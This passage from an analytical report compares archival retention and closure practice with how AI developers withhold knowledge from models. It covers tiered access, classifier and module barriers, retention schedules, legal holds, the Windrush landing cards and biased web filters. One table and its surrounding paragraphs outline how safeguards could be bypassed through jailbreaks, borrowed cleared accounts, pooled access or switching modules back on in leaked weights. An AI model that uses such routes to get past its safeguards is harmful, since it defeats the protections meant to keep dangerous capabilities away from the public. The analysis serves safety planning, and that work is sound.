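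Even after the data is graded, someone must decide how to handle a model trained on it. Staff at a census research centre can check a table of results before it leaves, but they could not check a model's weights in the same way because nobody can list what the weights contain. A model trained on the most restricted data should therefore probably carry the same restrictions, at least until tests show how much of that data a user could extract.

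### When users combine their access

Another problem with having many levels of access is that users can share what they get. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata studied this in *Capability-Gated Language Models* (September 2026), using a model with 1.7 billion weights. They adapted the model so that an operator could turn down 84 parts separately, each to one of ten levels. A user's access profile is the combination of levels set for those parts.

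If two restrictions apply to a user, the operator sets each dial to the lower of the two settings. The researchers proved that the combined profile is at least as secure as either restriction alone, provided that turning a dial down never makes the model better at the forbidden subject. That assumption failed in 383 of 2,016 measurements, where turning down one dial raised a score. But when they combined whole profiles and tested them on questions not used to choose the settings, no combination restored more than 2.4 percentage points of what a single restriction had removed, and on average the restrictions became stronger.

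Usefulness did not hold up as well when restrictions were combined. In a second model, no single restriction changed scores on unrelated subjects such as philosophy and history by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered them by 17.1. A simple example shows how harmless restrictions can combine to cause errors. Suppose that a model answers a question correctly as long as its preference for the right answer is above zero, and that this preference starts at 10. If two restrictions each reduce it by 6, the model still answers correctly under either one, but together they reduce the preference to −2 and the model gets the question wrong. Testing each restriction separately is therefore not enough, because a user who faces several may get a much worse model than any single test suggests.

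Users who pool their answers can do at least as much as the most privileged among them. If one has access to virology and another to cybersecurity, the group has both, just as a reader can recover more of a document by combining two copies that have different passages blacked out. An operator therefore has to assess a group by its combined access, which is hard when it doesn't know who is working together. Anthropic's rule against letting clients question the model directly should limit this sharing, but no technical barrier stops a cleared user from passing on an answer.

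The dials restricted knowledge only weakly. On new questions, the biology profile removed only 3.8 of the 40.1 points by which the model beat guessing. The chemistry profile removed 5.3 of 22.8, and the cyber profile slightly raised the score it was meant to lower. The results about combining access are more useful than the dials, because pooling is a problem for any system that gives people different levels of access.

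### What a determined outsider could still reach

The barriers differ most in what remains behind them if they fail.

| Barrier | How an uncleared person might get past it | What they would reach | What happens if the weights leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier at the output | Find a jailbreak, or borrow a cleared account | The full ability | The classifier no longer protects anything |
| Module inside the model | Borrow a cleared account, or break into the system that sets the switches | The full ability; a jailbreak alone reaches only what the core learned | The thief can turn on every module that leaks |
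| Restricted data | Steal the data, repeat the experiments, or get a cleared researcher to share it | Whatever the data can teach a model | A model that never learned from the data still lacks it |

Classifiers are the easiest to change. Anthropic was able to loosen Fable's biology rules within two months of release without retraining the model, and could have tightened them just as quickly. But the model still has the full ability behind the classifier, so a single universal jailbreak could expose a great deal. Modules would reduce that risk, but so far they have been shown to work only in experiments with models far smaller than commercial ones. Restricting data gives the most lasting protection as long as the data stays secret, but it can't protect anything already public.

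A developer could use all three. It might leave out the most dangerous data, put specialised virology in a module for approved laboratories, and use classifiers for requests that are dangerous only in context. An outsider would then need more than a clever prompt to reach the worst material. Someone with a borrowed account could still get past both the modules and the classifiers, so vetting users carefully would matter as much as the engineering.

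### Why open weights can have only one tier

None of the access systems above can enforce different tiers once people have the weights. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the classifiers. GRAM's switches are numbers in the software that runs the model, so they can also change every 0 to a 1. Huang and Singh assume that users cannot alter the weights or the computer that runs them, and Vanagas and colleagues make a similar assumption. These assumptions are reasonable for a company's own service but not for a model that anyone can download.

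Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the dangerous modules before publishing the weights. The public would then get something close to a filtered model, which people could still try to retrain. But everyone would get the same version, including virologists with a good reason to want the deleted knowledge.

The developer might then send the virology module only to approved laboratories. Each module in Roland and colleagues' 800-million-weight model had 49.2 million weights, or about 98 megabytes at two bytes per weight, which would fit easily on a memory stick. The modules of a leading model would be much larger, but still easy to copy. One dishonest or careless recipient could make the module public, and the developer could not then withdraw it the way Anthropic can withdraw access to Mythos.

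A licence can forbid people to restore or share a model's missing knowledge, and a company that offers an open-weight model as a service can vet its own customers. Neither stops someone who ignores the licence and runs a private copy. A developer that publishes weights must therefore choose one level of access for everybody, and the safe choice depends on the least trustworthy person likely to download the weights.

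## What would a retention schedule for an AI system's knowledge contain?

A reason for withholding information from an AI model may not last. A software flaw becomes less dangerous as people repair their systems, and the answers to a benchmark stop mattering once nobody uses the benchmark. Archivists plan for such changes with retention schedules. A developer could write a similar schedule for the knowledge it withholds from a model, but a trained model doesn't lose knowledge on a set date, and some knowledge becomes more dangerous with time.

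### One entry in a real schedule

After someone breaks into a US government computer system, officials write reports on what happened and what they did about it. Item 020 of the US National Archives' *General Records Schedule 3.2* (2023) covers these reports at every federal agency.

| Field | Content of item 020 |
|---|---|
| Class of record | Records of handling, reporting and following up computer security incidents |
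| Exception | Agencies must also document significant incidents in other records, with a schedule of their own |
| Event that starts the clock | The agency completes all necessary follow-up |
| Period | Three years, or longer if the agency needs the records for its work |
| Final action | Destroy |
| Legal authority | DAA-GRS-2013-0006-0002 |

Archivists call the event that starts the retention period the cutoff. If an agency discovered a break-in in March 2024 and finished its follow-up in June 2025, it could destroy the file three years later, in June 2028. The rule was clear in 2024, even though nobody could work out the date yet. For other entries, the period starts when the record is created. Agencies destroy full copies of network traffic after 72 hours and security logs after 30 months, unless they need them for longer.

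The authority number identifies the approval that makes destruction lawful. Under the National Archives' *Federal Records Management* guidance, agencies may not destroy anything without an approved schedule and must treat unscheduled records as permanent. If someone forgets to write an entry, the agency keeps too many records, which it can correct later.

The guidance also discourages the instruction "destroy when no longer needed", because this instruction is difficult to automate and leaves the decision to individual staff, who may keep records too long or destroy them too early. Tying destruction to the closure of an office is also a problem, because the office may stay open for decades. A good cutoff is an event that someone will notice and date, such as the end of a case.

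### Classes instead of single records

Schedules set rules for each series of records. The National Archives' *Guide to Inventorying, Scheduling, and Disposition of Federal Records* (2025) defines a series as records kept together because they concern the same subject or function, result from the same activity, document the same kind of transaction, or are related in some other way. One decision can then cover thousands of files, including files that don't exist yet. Offices with the same kind of file treat it the same way, and a rule made in advance gives an official less room to destroy a particular file because it is embarrassing.

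All agencies pay bills, hire staff and have security problems, so the National Archives issues mandatory general schedules for these common records. Each agency drafts its own schedule for records of work that only it does. The National Archives' *Request for Disposition Authority* (2014), the form behind some of the general entries for financial records, lists 34 older entries that one new entry replaced.

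Under that entry, agencies may destroy most records of payments six years after the final payment, but not accounts relating to American Indians. The government manages property on their behalf, and someone may need the accounts in a lawsuit over that management.

AI developers could share a general schedule for subjects that concern all of them, such as weapons and benchmark answers, and each add its own entries. Sharing would help because a subject one developer leaves out of its model may still be available from another's.

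A single entry can cover several series if they share a function and a final action. A shared final action is not enough. "Anything dangerous" would therefore be a poor class for a model's schedule, because it would put attack code and virology on the same timetable, although virology may still be dangerous in a year, when attack code may be harmless.

Sorting records into classes can also be difficult. Watkins and Twist, in *Can AI appraise Te Papa's public records?*, describe a test at New Zealand's national museum, which has 32,000 records to appraise. They asked an OpenAI model to match records to the classes in the museum's schedules. At first the model invented classes. With clearer instructions, hints and automatic checks, it chose a plausible class about 75% of the time and cost about NZ$12 per 1,000 records.

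But two classes could fit the same description and lead to different results. The museum would keep a file classed as research and transfer one classed as agency history to the national archive. Checking the model's choices also took a lot of time, and the museum decided not to go ahead for now.

Developers would probably find sorting even harder. An official can often tell a file's class from the office that made it, but a web page usually comes with no such information, so a classifier has to infer the class from the text. If it puts a page in the wrong class, the page gets the wrong retention period.

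### Legal holds and OpenAI's chat logs

Courts and investigators can interrupt a schedule. The National Archives' *Holds on Operational Records and Other Related Documentary Materials* (2020) defines a hold as an agency's temporary suspension of disposition for legal, audit or investigative needs. The agency keeps the records even if their retention period has ended, and resumes the normal schedule when the hold is lifted.

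The legal hold on OpenAI's chat logs shows how broad such orders can be. When someone deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI normally removes it from its systems within 30 days. *The New York Times* and other news organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted the deleted conversations as possible evidence. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete.

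On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or privacy laws might require it. OpenAI had not said that it would do so without an order.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered consumer accounts and much of the business use of its models. OpenAI stored the data separately, and only a small legal and security team could open it. Because a hold can preserve only what an organisation has or goes on to collect, the order did not affect business customers whose agreements meant that OpenAI never stored their conversations.

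In June, Judge Sidney Stein refused to undo the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. His reasoning strongly supports holds in general, since deleted records may differ from the ones that remain. But the order burdened millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit and believed that their conversations were gone.

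The two sides later agreed to end the duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September, and the court approved the agreement on 9 October, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep some data from April to September 2025, but not conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the judge to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting chat logs, as Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported.

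If a schedule for training data called for deleting a dataset, a hold could stop the deletion. The developer could still lock the dataset away, as OpenAI did with the logs, and leave it out of training.

### An illustrative schedule for a model

The schedule below is original to this report, and its periods are only examples. The developer would keep each class out of its general models until the action in the last column is taken.

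| Class | What starts the clock | Review | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack code for an unpatched flaw | The supplier releases a patch | Every 90 days, until 95% of known systems have the patch | Stop blocking the code, and allow it in the next training run |
| Methods for making pathogens more dangerous | Nothing; the exclusion has no expiry date | Before training each new generation of models | Renew the exclusion, and redraw its boundary if tests justify a change |
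| Private facts about individuals | The developer collects the text, or the person objects | Before each training run, and at least once a year | Delete the developer's copy, and block the facts in models already trained |
| Answers to a current benchmark | The benchmark's makers retire it | Once a year until then | Allow the answers in the next training run |
| Research under embargo | The developer receives the draft | On the planned publication date | Delete the draft and allow the published version, or set a new date if publication is late |

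Most of these entries resemble closure more than destruction, because the developer restricts access for a time and then allows it. The developer deletes only private facts and embargoed drafts.

The schedule uses a 95% figure because "when the patch is widely installed" has the same fault as "when no longer needed". The figure is still a compromise. If 200,000 systems run the affected program, 10,000 of them remain open to attack when the restriction ends, and some will belong to hospitals. Withholding the code for longer might not protect them much, since attackers can often work out a flaw by studying the patch.

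The benchmark entry needs a fallback, because a benchmark's makers may lose interest without announcing that they have retired it. A developer could treat the benchmark as retired if no leading company has reported a score on it for two years.

A schedule also needs a default for anything it doesn't list. American agencies keep unlisted records, which protects them from destroying something they can't get back. A developer can't easily be this cautious. Nobody could list every harmless subject, so leaving out all the unlisted ones would ruin the model. Unlisted text therefore has to go in, and if someone forgets to list a dangerous subject, the developer may not notice until the model has learned it.

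### Training runs and expiry dates

An agency can destroy a paper file on the day its retention period ends, but a change to a developer's training corpus has no effect until the developer trains another model. Suppose the developer starts a training run every 12 months and releases the resulting model four months later. If a rule changes on a random day, the next run will start six months later on average, and the first model to reflect the change will be released four months after that. Some users may stay with the old model for another year.

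This delay does little harm when a restriction ends. Someone who needs the newly permitted text can paste it into a question or let the model find it on the web. The delay does much more harm when a restriction begins, because existing models may already contain the restricted knowledge. The developer can then try to remove it by unlearning, which often fails, or put a barrier around the model, or withdraw the model from use.

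The length of a restriction should therefore influence how the developer enforces it. A classifier suits attack code that will be harmless in a few months, because the developer can update the classifier within a day. Filtering the code out of the training data would achieve little, since the danger may have passed before the filtered model is ready. The pathogen entry has no end date, so the cost and delay of filtering are easier to justify.

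The attack-code entry has another gap. It covers only code that somebody has already written, and a rule about training text does not stop a capable model from writing its own, as Claude Opus 5 did.

Some agencies already schedule whole models. The National Archives' *What is a Records Schedule?* (2022), a training video, includes an entry for computer models that predict weather and climate. The agency using a model deletes it three years after discontinuing it and successfully introducing a new version. If an AI developer retired a model and nobody else had the weights, the public would lose access to everything the model had learned. A schedule could end any restriction that applies only to that model when the developer retires it.

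A developer can retire a model without destroying it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A retired model whose weights are kept is closed in the archival sense, and its developer still has to guard them.

### Europe's limit on storing personal data

Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5 of the GDPR, an organisation may keep personal data in a form that identifies people only for as long as it needs the data for its stated purpose. The law gives no number of years, so organisations are expected to set their own time limits for deletion or periodic review, much as an archivist does in a schedule. They may keep data longer for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics if they have suitable safeguards.

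The principle requires a European company to have a reason for keeping personal data, which reverses the American rule that a government agency needs authority to destroy a record. The entry for private facts follows the European approach by requiring the developer to justify keeping its copy at every review.

Under this principle, a developer that collected forum posts to train one model should delete them when it no longer needs them for that purpose. But the developer may argue that it still needs the posts to check its filters or to train the next model, and the principle alone does not determine how long that argument remains valid.

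A time limit is harder to apply to a model than to a dataset. *AI and GDPR*, from the French data protection regulator CNIL, points out that a model may have memorised personal data. If a model can repeat someone's diagnosis, deleting the forum post that contained it does not end the storage. A developer might delete the post in 2026 to meet the dataset's time limit but keep the model in service until 2029, and the diagnosis would remain recoverable for those three years.

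By contrast, Article 18 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years after putting a system on the market. *AI Data Retention Strategy under the GDPR and the EU AI Act*, by the consultancy TechGDPR, argues that this does not override the GDPR's storage limitation principle, and that providers must still delete the raw personal data sooner. A developer would therefore need a short retention period for the private text and a long one for its description of the dataset.

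### Hazards that fade and hazards that grow

Sensitive records usually become less sensitive over time. People die, military plans go out of date, and officials no longer have careers to protect. The National Archives' guidance allows agencies to transfer permanent records only after they have finished their business with them and the records have become less sensitive. Fixed closure periods, such as the 72 years for American census forms, depend on the same expectation.

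An archivist can usually assume that a record will be safer to open in 30 years than it is today. But the design of a nuclear weapon can stay dangerous for generations, and anonymous hospital records can become more sensitive as other datasets appear that help identify the patients.

For a model, the danger of a text depends partly on how much the text adds to what an attacker already has, and partly on how much the model can do with it. Suppose that the text's value to an attacker halves every *h* years, while the model's ability to use it doubles every *d* years. If the danger is the product of the two, then after *t* years it has changed by a factor of:

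2<sup>(*t*/*d* − *t*/*h*)</sup>

The danger falls only if *h* is smaller than *d*, meaning the text loses value faster than models improve. Suppose models' ability doubles every year. If attack code loses half its value every three months as people install the patch, its danger after one year is 2<sup>(1 − 4)</sup>, or an eighth of what it was. If a method for altering a pathogen loses half its value only every 20 years, its danger after five years is 2<sup>(5 − 0.25)</sup>, or about 27 times what it was.

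These rates are invented, and nobody can yet measure a model's ability to cause harm on a scale like this. The calculation still shows why an expiry date makes sense for attack code and could be reckless for pathogen methods. If the developer copied a 30-year closure period from an archive, it would open the pathogen material to a far more capable model than the one it was worried about.

A growing danger doesn't always strengthen the case for exclusion. A more capable model may be able to work out the missing material from ordinary biology, so the filter would have the same drawbacks as before but protect people less. In experiments so far, filtering has instead reduced this ability more in larger models, though none was close to the size of the leading ones. New vaccines or better screening of DNA orders could reduce the danger. A review would therefore have to measure both what a model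 can do with the knowledge and how much of that ability the filter removes.

A good minimum would be to review the schedule before each new generation of models, with an extra review whenever a model's score on a dangerous task jumps. Reviews at fixed intervals would be too slow. American agencies have to review their schedules every five years once the schedules are at least ten years old, but Claude Opus 5 came out only eight weeks after Opus 4.8 and was far better at exploiting flaws.

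Sometimes waiting for the next review would be too late, and archives have rules for such emergencies. The National Archives can withdraw an agency's authority to destroy records if destruction would harm individual rights or the government's interests. In wartime, the head of an agency can have records outside the continental United States destroyed, regardless of the schedule, if keeping them would harm American interests. A developer would need a similar power to impose restrictions between reviews. It could immediately block the model from producing output on a subject, then decide before the next training run whether to filter the text from the training data as well.

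## What does a wrong exclusion cost, and can it be undone?

A developer that can restrict a subject quickly can also restrict the wrong one, and that mistake is hard to notice. Somebody may report a model that gives out something dangerous, but when a model lacks something useful, most users will never find out what they missed. Archives have the same problem with records that nobody kept.

### Archival silence

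Historians call the absence of people or events from surviving records an archival silence. In *Silencing the past* (first published in 1995), the anthropologist Trouillot (2015) described four moments at which silences arise: when people create sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts to tell a story, and when they later decide which stories matter. A hospital's cleaners could be left out at any of these moments. The board's minutes may never mention them, an archivist may discard the staff rotas, a historian may ignore the rotas that survive, and readers may not think cleaners belong in the history of medicine.

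Trouillot stressed that different silences in the historical record need different remedies. He recovered the story of a forgotten colonel of the Haitian Revolution, a former slave, by rearranging evidence that was already in the sources. That method can't recover a record that an archivist has destroyed.

If a developer filtered a community's writing out of a training corpus, the developer can put it back. If the writing is missing because the community seldom wrote online, someone has to go and collect it, as Jo and Gebru proposed for their dataset of American English.

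Later archival writers have looked at who causes silences and who suffers from them. Michelle Caswell and colleagues interviewed South Asian American educators about finding almost nobody like themselves in archives, and called this experience "symbolic annihilation". Rodney Carter, in *Of Things Said and Unsaid* (2006), argued that powerful people impose silences on others, but that some groups choose silence and archivists should respect that choice. So more inclusion is not always the remedy, as the Hopi Tribe's agreement about images of its ceremonies shows.

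Desai and colleagues note that silences can result from chance and circumstance as well as deliberate omission. An official can leave out a group without thinking about it, because the filing system has no category for that group. This seems to have happened in one of the best-documented cases of regret over destroyed records.

### The Windrush landing cards

The Windrush generation are people who moved to Britain from the Caribbean and other parts of the Commonwealth between 1948 and 1973. The Immigration Act 1971, which took effect in 1973, let those already settled stay indefinitely. But the National Audit Office's *Handling of the Windrush situation* (2018) found that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had kept no record of who had this right and had given many of those who did no document to prove it.

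The Home Office kept some landing cards, slips that recorded a passenger's arrival, in a basement. According to Channel 4, the UK Border Agency approved a plan in June 2009 to dispose of millions of paper records, and it destroyed the cards in October 2010. Data protection law barred organisations from keeping personal information for longer than necessary, and the agency judged the cards to be of "limited value".

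Alan Johnson was home secretary when the agency approved the plan. In the BBC's *Windrush*, he said he had not known about the decision, which covered a "mass of paperwork that had built up over 50 years". Caroline Nokes, then immigration minister, told Parliament in a written answer, *Immigration* (Nokes, 2018), that nobody had specifically decided to destroy Windrush records. The Home Office had never categorised records that way, she explained, and any such papers would have been destroyed when the retention period for the wider collection ended.

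From 2012 the government pursued what it called a "hostile environment" for illegal immigrants, and laws passed in 2014 and 2016 led landlords, employers and banks to check people's immigration status. People who had lived in Britain since childhood now needed evidence of it. *Windrush Lessons Learned Review* (Williams, 2020), the official inquiry, reported that staff sometimes asked for evidence for every year of residence, which often meant more than 40 years.

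A 2006 Home Office instruction had been much more generous. It told staff that applicants who had settled before 1973 might have trouble finding documents, and that other persuasive evidence would be enough, such as having married and raised a family in Britain before that date. An old landing card matters less under that rule than under one that requires documents for every year.

Some people lost jobs, homes or medical care, and the Home Office detained or removed others. The scandal became public in the spring of 2018. By the end of September, the government had given 2,658 people documents confirming their status. It had also reviewed 11,800 cases of detention or removal involving people from the Caribbean, and identified 18 people it had most likely wronged. The National Audit Office criticised the government for not searching for people from other Commonwealth countries.

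### Did losing the cards matter?

Casalicchio (2018), in *Fury over revelation that Home Office destroyed thousands of Windrush landing cards*, reported a former employee's account that staff got rid of the landing cards during an office move. According to the BBC, officials had used the cards to help people prove their right to remain. The Home Office replied that a card showed only when someone had arrived, not that they had lived in Britain since.

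Two immigration barristers told Channel 4 that this understated the cards' value. Damian Krushner accepted that a card alone would not usually be enough, but said it could support other evidence. He thought the number of people whose status a card would now change was "very low – but not zero". Adrian Berry said losing the cards had made people's lives harder, but that the hostile environment policy had done the serious damage.

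It isn't clear how many cards there were, and nobody can check now that they have been destroyed. Nokes said in an earlier answer that officials had completed very few for Commonwealth citizens, because most had not needed to fill in a landing card until the 1971 Act took effect. *The destruction of the 'Windrush' disembarkation cards* (Boyd, Woollard and colleagues, 2018) describes the cards as a record of about half a million migrants, but it takes that figure from a 1991 study of Caribbean migration, so it can't be a count of what was in the basement.

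In one of the cases that Williams describes, a man named Nathaniel, who had moved to Britain in the mid-1950s, went on holiday to Jamaica in 2001, and immigration authorities refused to let him back in. The cards still existed then, so their destruction did not cause the refusal, but they did not protect him either. He died in Jamaica nine years later, unable to afford treatment for prostate cancer.

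The destruction is unlikely to have been a deliberate part of the government's policy of hostility to immigrants, because the agency approved the disposal about three years before the government announced that policy. The historian Dora Vargha, writing in The Conversation, still found it difficult not to connect the two. The destruction probably hurt a small number of people who had little other proof of their status. The larger failures were that the Home Office never recorded people's status and later punished them for being unable to prove it.

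Boyd and colleagues regretted a different loss, because researchers might have used the cards to trace a group of migrants and study their health in old age. Other researchers had similarly used Scottish schoolchildren's intelligence tests from the 1930s and 1940s to study how thinking changes over a lifetime. Boyd and colleagues also pointed out that the data protection law of the time had exemptions for research. If officials destroyed the cards because they thought the law required it, they had probably misread it.

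In a review of their article, the information scientist Lomas (2018) accepted their general concern but wanted a stronger case for keeping the cards. The National Archives already holds passenger lists that record some of the same facts, so the cards might have failed Schellenberg's test of uniqueness. She also noted that The National Archives has traditionally put more effort into keeping policy papers than complete sets of personal data. Cook's method leads to similar choices, which make sense for studying a government but are little help to someone who needs proof of their arrival.

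Lomas thought the incentives now favour destroying records. The UK's data regulator fined the credit agency Equifax £500,000 after a data breach, and noted that the company had kept personal data for longer than it needed. An organisation can be fined for keeping too much, but may never learn that it destroyed something useful. AI developers could face a similar imbalance if people blamed them for every dangerous answer but never for a missing one.

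### What early web filters threw away

The filtering of C4 in 2019 involved a similar mistake. It removed every page that contained a word from a list of "bad words", which staff at the stock-photo company Shutterstock had originally compiled to keep those words out of search suggestions. Leaving a sexual word out of search suggestions is reasonable, but discarding a whole page of medical advice because the word appears in it once is much less so.

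In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined what the list had removed. They used a program to sort a sample of 100,000 excluded pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Among words for people's identities, those for sexual orientations were the most likely to appear on excluded pages. The researchers also read a sample of excluded pages containing the word "gay" and found that 36% were neither offensive nor sexual.

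They also used a program to estimate the dialect of each page. By that estimate, the list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with about 6% in White-aligned English. Such programs make mistakes, and very little of the corpus was in the first two dialects, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Removing 42% of the pages in African American English leaves a model with very little text from which to learn that dialect.

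Quality filters had a less obvious bias. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the kind of filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, which preferred text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. When they ran it on articles from American high school newspapers, it gave higher scores to those from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas.

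The filter mostly measured how closely a text resembled its examples. It did not reliably prefer factual news sources to unreliable ones, or Pulitzer Prize-winning books to other books, so its exclusions are hard to defend as judgments of accuracy or good writing. Whoever chose the examples also chose whose English counted as good, probably without meaning to.

These studies describe filters from 2019 and 2020. Newer filters for dangerous subjects are more precise, but the researchers who tested them checked which subjects their models had lost, not whose writing the filters had removed. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, the 2026 audit, still found filters discarding useful health advice. Developers also reuse old rules; Desai and colleagues report that Dolma's creators took some of their quality rules from C4.

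### When removing bad text makes a model worse

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured how filtering training data affects the model. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each, changing one thing about the data at a time. In one set of experiments, they scored every document in C4 and The Pile for toxicity (such as insults, threats and profanity) and removed those above a threshold. In another, they removed documents that a quality classifier had scored poorly. They then tested the models on 30 sets of questions and measured how often they produced toxic text.

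The two filters had opposite effects. Removing toxic documents made the models less toxic but worse at answering questions. It also made them worse at recognising toxic language, a problem for anyone who wants to use a model to moderate a forum. Removing low-quality documents made the models more toxic but better at answering questions, despite having less training data.

The most toxic documents scored higher for quality, on average, than the least toxic ones. Books in particular were long, readable and well written, and contained more toxic language than any other source in The Pile. A developer who filters for quality therefore ends up with a dataset that has a larger share of books, including the insults and threats in them.

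Those models are small and old by current standards, but a 2025 experiment supports the idea that a model can benefit from some exposure to bad text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues trained models with about a billion weights on C4 and added increasing amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the more toxic its answers were at first, but its toxicity also became easier to correct.

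The explanation is that a model's internal representation of an idea becomes more distinct as the model sees more examples. Researchers can often find a pattern of activity that corresponds to an idea such as toxicity, and weaken it while the model is writing. If the model has seen few examples, the pattern tends to overlap with those for other ideas, so weakening it does more damage. After this kind of correction, the models trained with about 10% 4chan text were less toxic than the models trained on clean text, and kept their general abilities.

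*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite much of the harmful web text with context explaining the harm, instead of simply deleting it, and added examples of refusals. Together with other changes, this reduced the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 38.8% to 8.4%, without making the model worse at general tasks.

These results are a much better argument against removing everything unpleasant from training data than against removing a narrow technical subject. They don't show that a model should be trained on instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. A developer wants a model to recognise toxicity, but most models don't need laboratory methods, and Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still learn to refuse questions about the missing subject.

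### The cost to defenders

Some people need dangerous knowledge for their work. In *Learning from prepandemic data to forecast viral escape* (2023), Thadani, Gurev and colleagues trained a model on viral proteins sequenced before 2020. It predicted many of the mutations that later helped the Covid-19 virus evade antibodies. Vaccine designers would like such predictions before a new variant spreads, but a developer that excluded all viral proteins from the training data would remove what a model needs to make those predictions.

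Security staff have less time. If a hospital's systems stop working at night, the person on duty may need to know within an hour what a strange program does, and a model that has never seen attack code is poorly suited to help.

A developer can restore access to people like these by vetting them, which works well when the knowledge is in the model behind a barrier. The hospital can apply before anything goes wrong, and the staff member can then ask the question freely. Vetting works less well for a small clinic that hadn't heard of the scheme before it needed an answer, because even Anthropic's fastest target for a decision is two days.

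If the developer filtered the knowledge out, vetting alone can't restore it, because the model doesn't have it. The developer has to train another version or add a module. For an open-weight protein model, though, the vaccine laboratory may be able to do this itself. Maiwald and colleagues' filters are easy to undo, which is a weakness, but it also means that a wrong exclusion would be only a small obstacle for a competent virologist.

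Vetting also does nothing for people who don't know that they are missing something. Chen and colleagues found that an overly broad filter can weaken a model's knowledge of ordinary biology, but a nursing student who gets a poor answer about infection control will not apply for a virology licence. Small losses spread across many people are easy to leave out of the calculation, just as nobody in 2009 counted the people who might one day need a landing card.

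### Which mistakes can be undone?

An archivist who wrongly destroys a record cannot get it back, whereas a developer who wrongly includes a text in the training data may be unable to undo the mistake after publishing the model's weights.

| Decision | Can someone reverse it? | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the only copy of a record | No | Nothing can replace it, although other records may contain some of the facts |
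| Close a record | Yes | A decision to open it |
| Leave text out of training but keep a copy | Yes | Further training, or a new model |
| Leave text out and keep no copy | Only if another copy survives | Finding it, then the same training |
| Include knowledge in a closed model | Mostly | A classifier, or withdrawing the model; answers already given stay out |
| Include knowledge in an open-weight model | No | Nobody can recall the copies |

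A developer who rejects a web page without keeping a copy may be unable to retrieve it later. *When Online Content Disappears* (Pew Research Center, 2024) found that 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. Keeping the rejected text takes little storage. If a filter removed 1% of a corpus the size of Dolma, the rejected text would take up 54 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. A developer would have to guard a collection of weapons papers carefully, and should not keep private facts about people this way at all, but most wrongly rejected text falls into neither category.

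Retraining a leading model from scratch can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a developer will seldom do it to correct one mistake. Instead, it can usually train the existing model further on the missing text or wait for the next model. Further training may not repair everything. Longpre and colleagues found that models did worse on text from a different period than their pretraining data, even after substantial fine-tuning. A missing dialect may be more like a missing period than a missing set of facts, because it affects how a model handles language in general.

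### Which mistake to prefer

The comparison suggests a rule for doubtful cases. Let *p* be the chance that a subject is dangerous enough to exclude. Let *H* be the harm from including it if it is dangerous, and *C* the cost of excluding it if it isn't. A developer should exclude the subject when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Both *C* and *H* depend on how long a mistake lasts. Suppose a wrong exclusion does users one unit of harm a month, and a wrong inclusion does five. On the training timetable in the previous section, correcting an exclusion takes ten months on average, so *C* is 10. The developer of a closed model might block a dangerous subject within a month, which makes *H* 5. The developer of an open-weight model can't block it, so if people use the model for ten years, *H* is 600.

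A closed model can also become an open one if someone steals its weights. With a 5% chance of an early theft, the average harm rises from 5 to about 35. The table shows how likely the danger has to be before exclusion is the better choice. The last column assumes that nobody notices a wrong exclusion for five years, which raises *C* to 70.

| Model | If someone notices a wrong exclusion at once | If nobody notices for five years |
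|---|---|---|
| Closed, weights secure | 67% | 93% |
| Closed, 5% chance of theft | 22% | 67% |
| Open-weight | 2% | 10% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them. The developer of a closed model should usually include a doubtful subject and restrict access to it, because it can correct either mistake and can change access restrictions more quickly than the training corpus. The developer of an open-weight model should usually leave the subject out, because it can add the knowledge later but cannot withdraw it after release. If a closed model is poorly secured, the case for leaving the subject out is much stronger. Excluding a subject is a worse choice for any developer that fails to notice wrong exclusions, so a developer that filters heavily should look for what it has wrongly removed.

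The calculation treats harm as building up month by month, but a single epidemic could do more damage than all the wrong exclusions combined. Even the developer of a closed model may therefore be right to exclude knowledge on a small suspicion that it could help start one. If a similar open-weight model already contains the knowledge, however, excluding it from another model prevents little harm, and *H* may be close to zero. A filter that people can easily undo also prevents only part of the harm.

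The developer of an open-weight model could offer it as a closed service for several months before publishing the weights, which can never be recalled, and watch for both kinds of mistake while it can still correct them. Users would have to wait for the weights, and some dangerous abilities might not show up in that time, but the developer would find at least some of its errors.

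## Who should decide, and what record should the decision leave?

People can object to an exclusion only if they know about it. An AI developer usually decides alone what to withhold from a model and publishes little about the decision. Public archives divide this kind of decision among several parties and keep a record that readers can consult. A dispute over US immigration records tested how well this arrangement works when an agency's records document how it treated people.

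### How the power is divided

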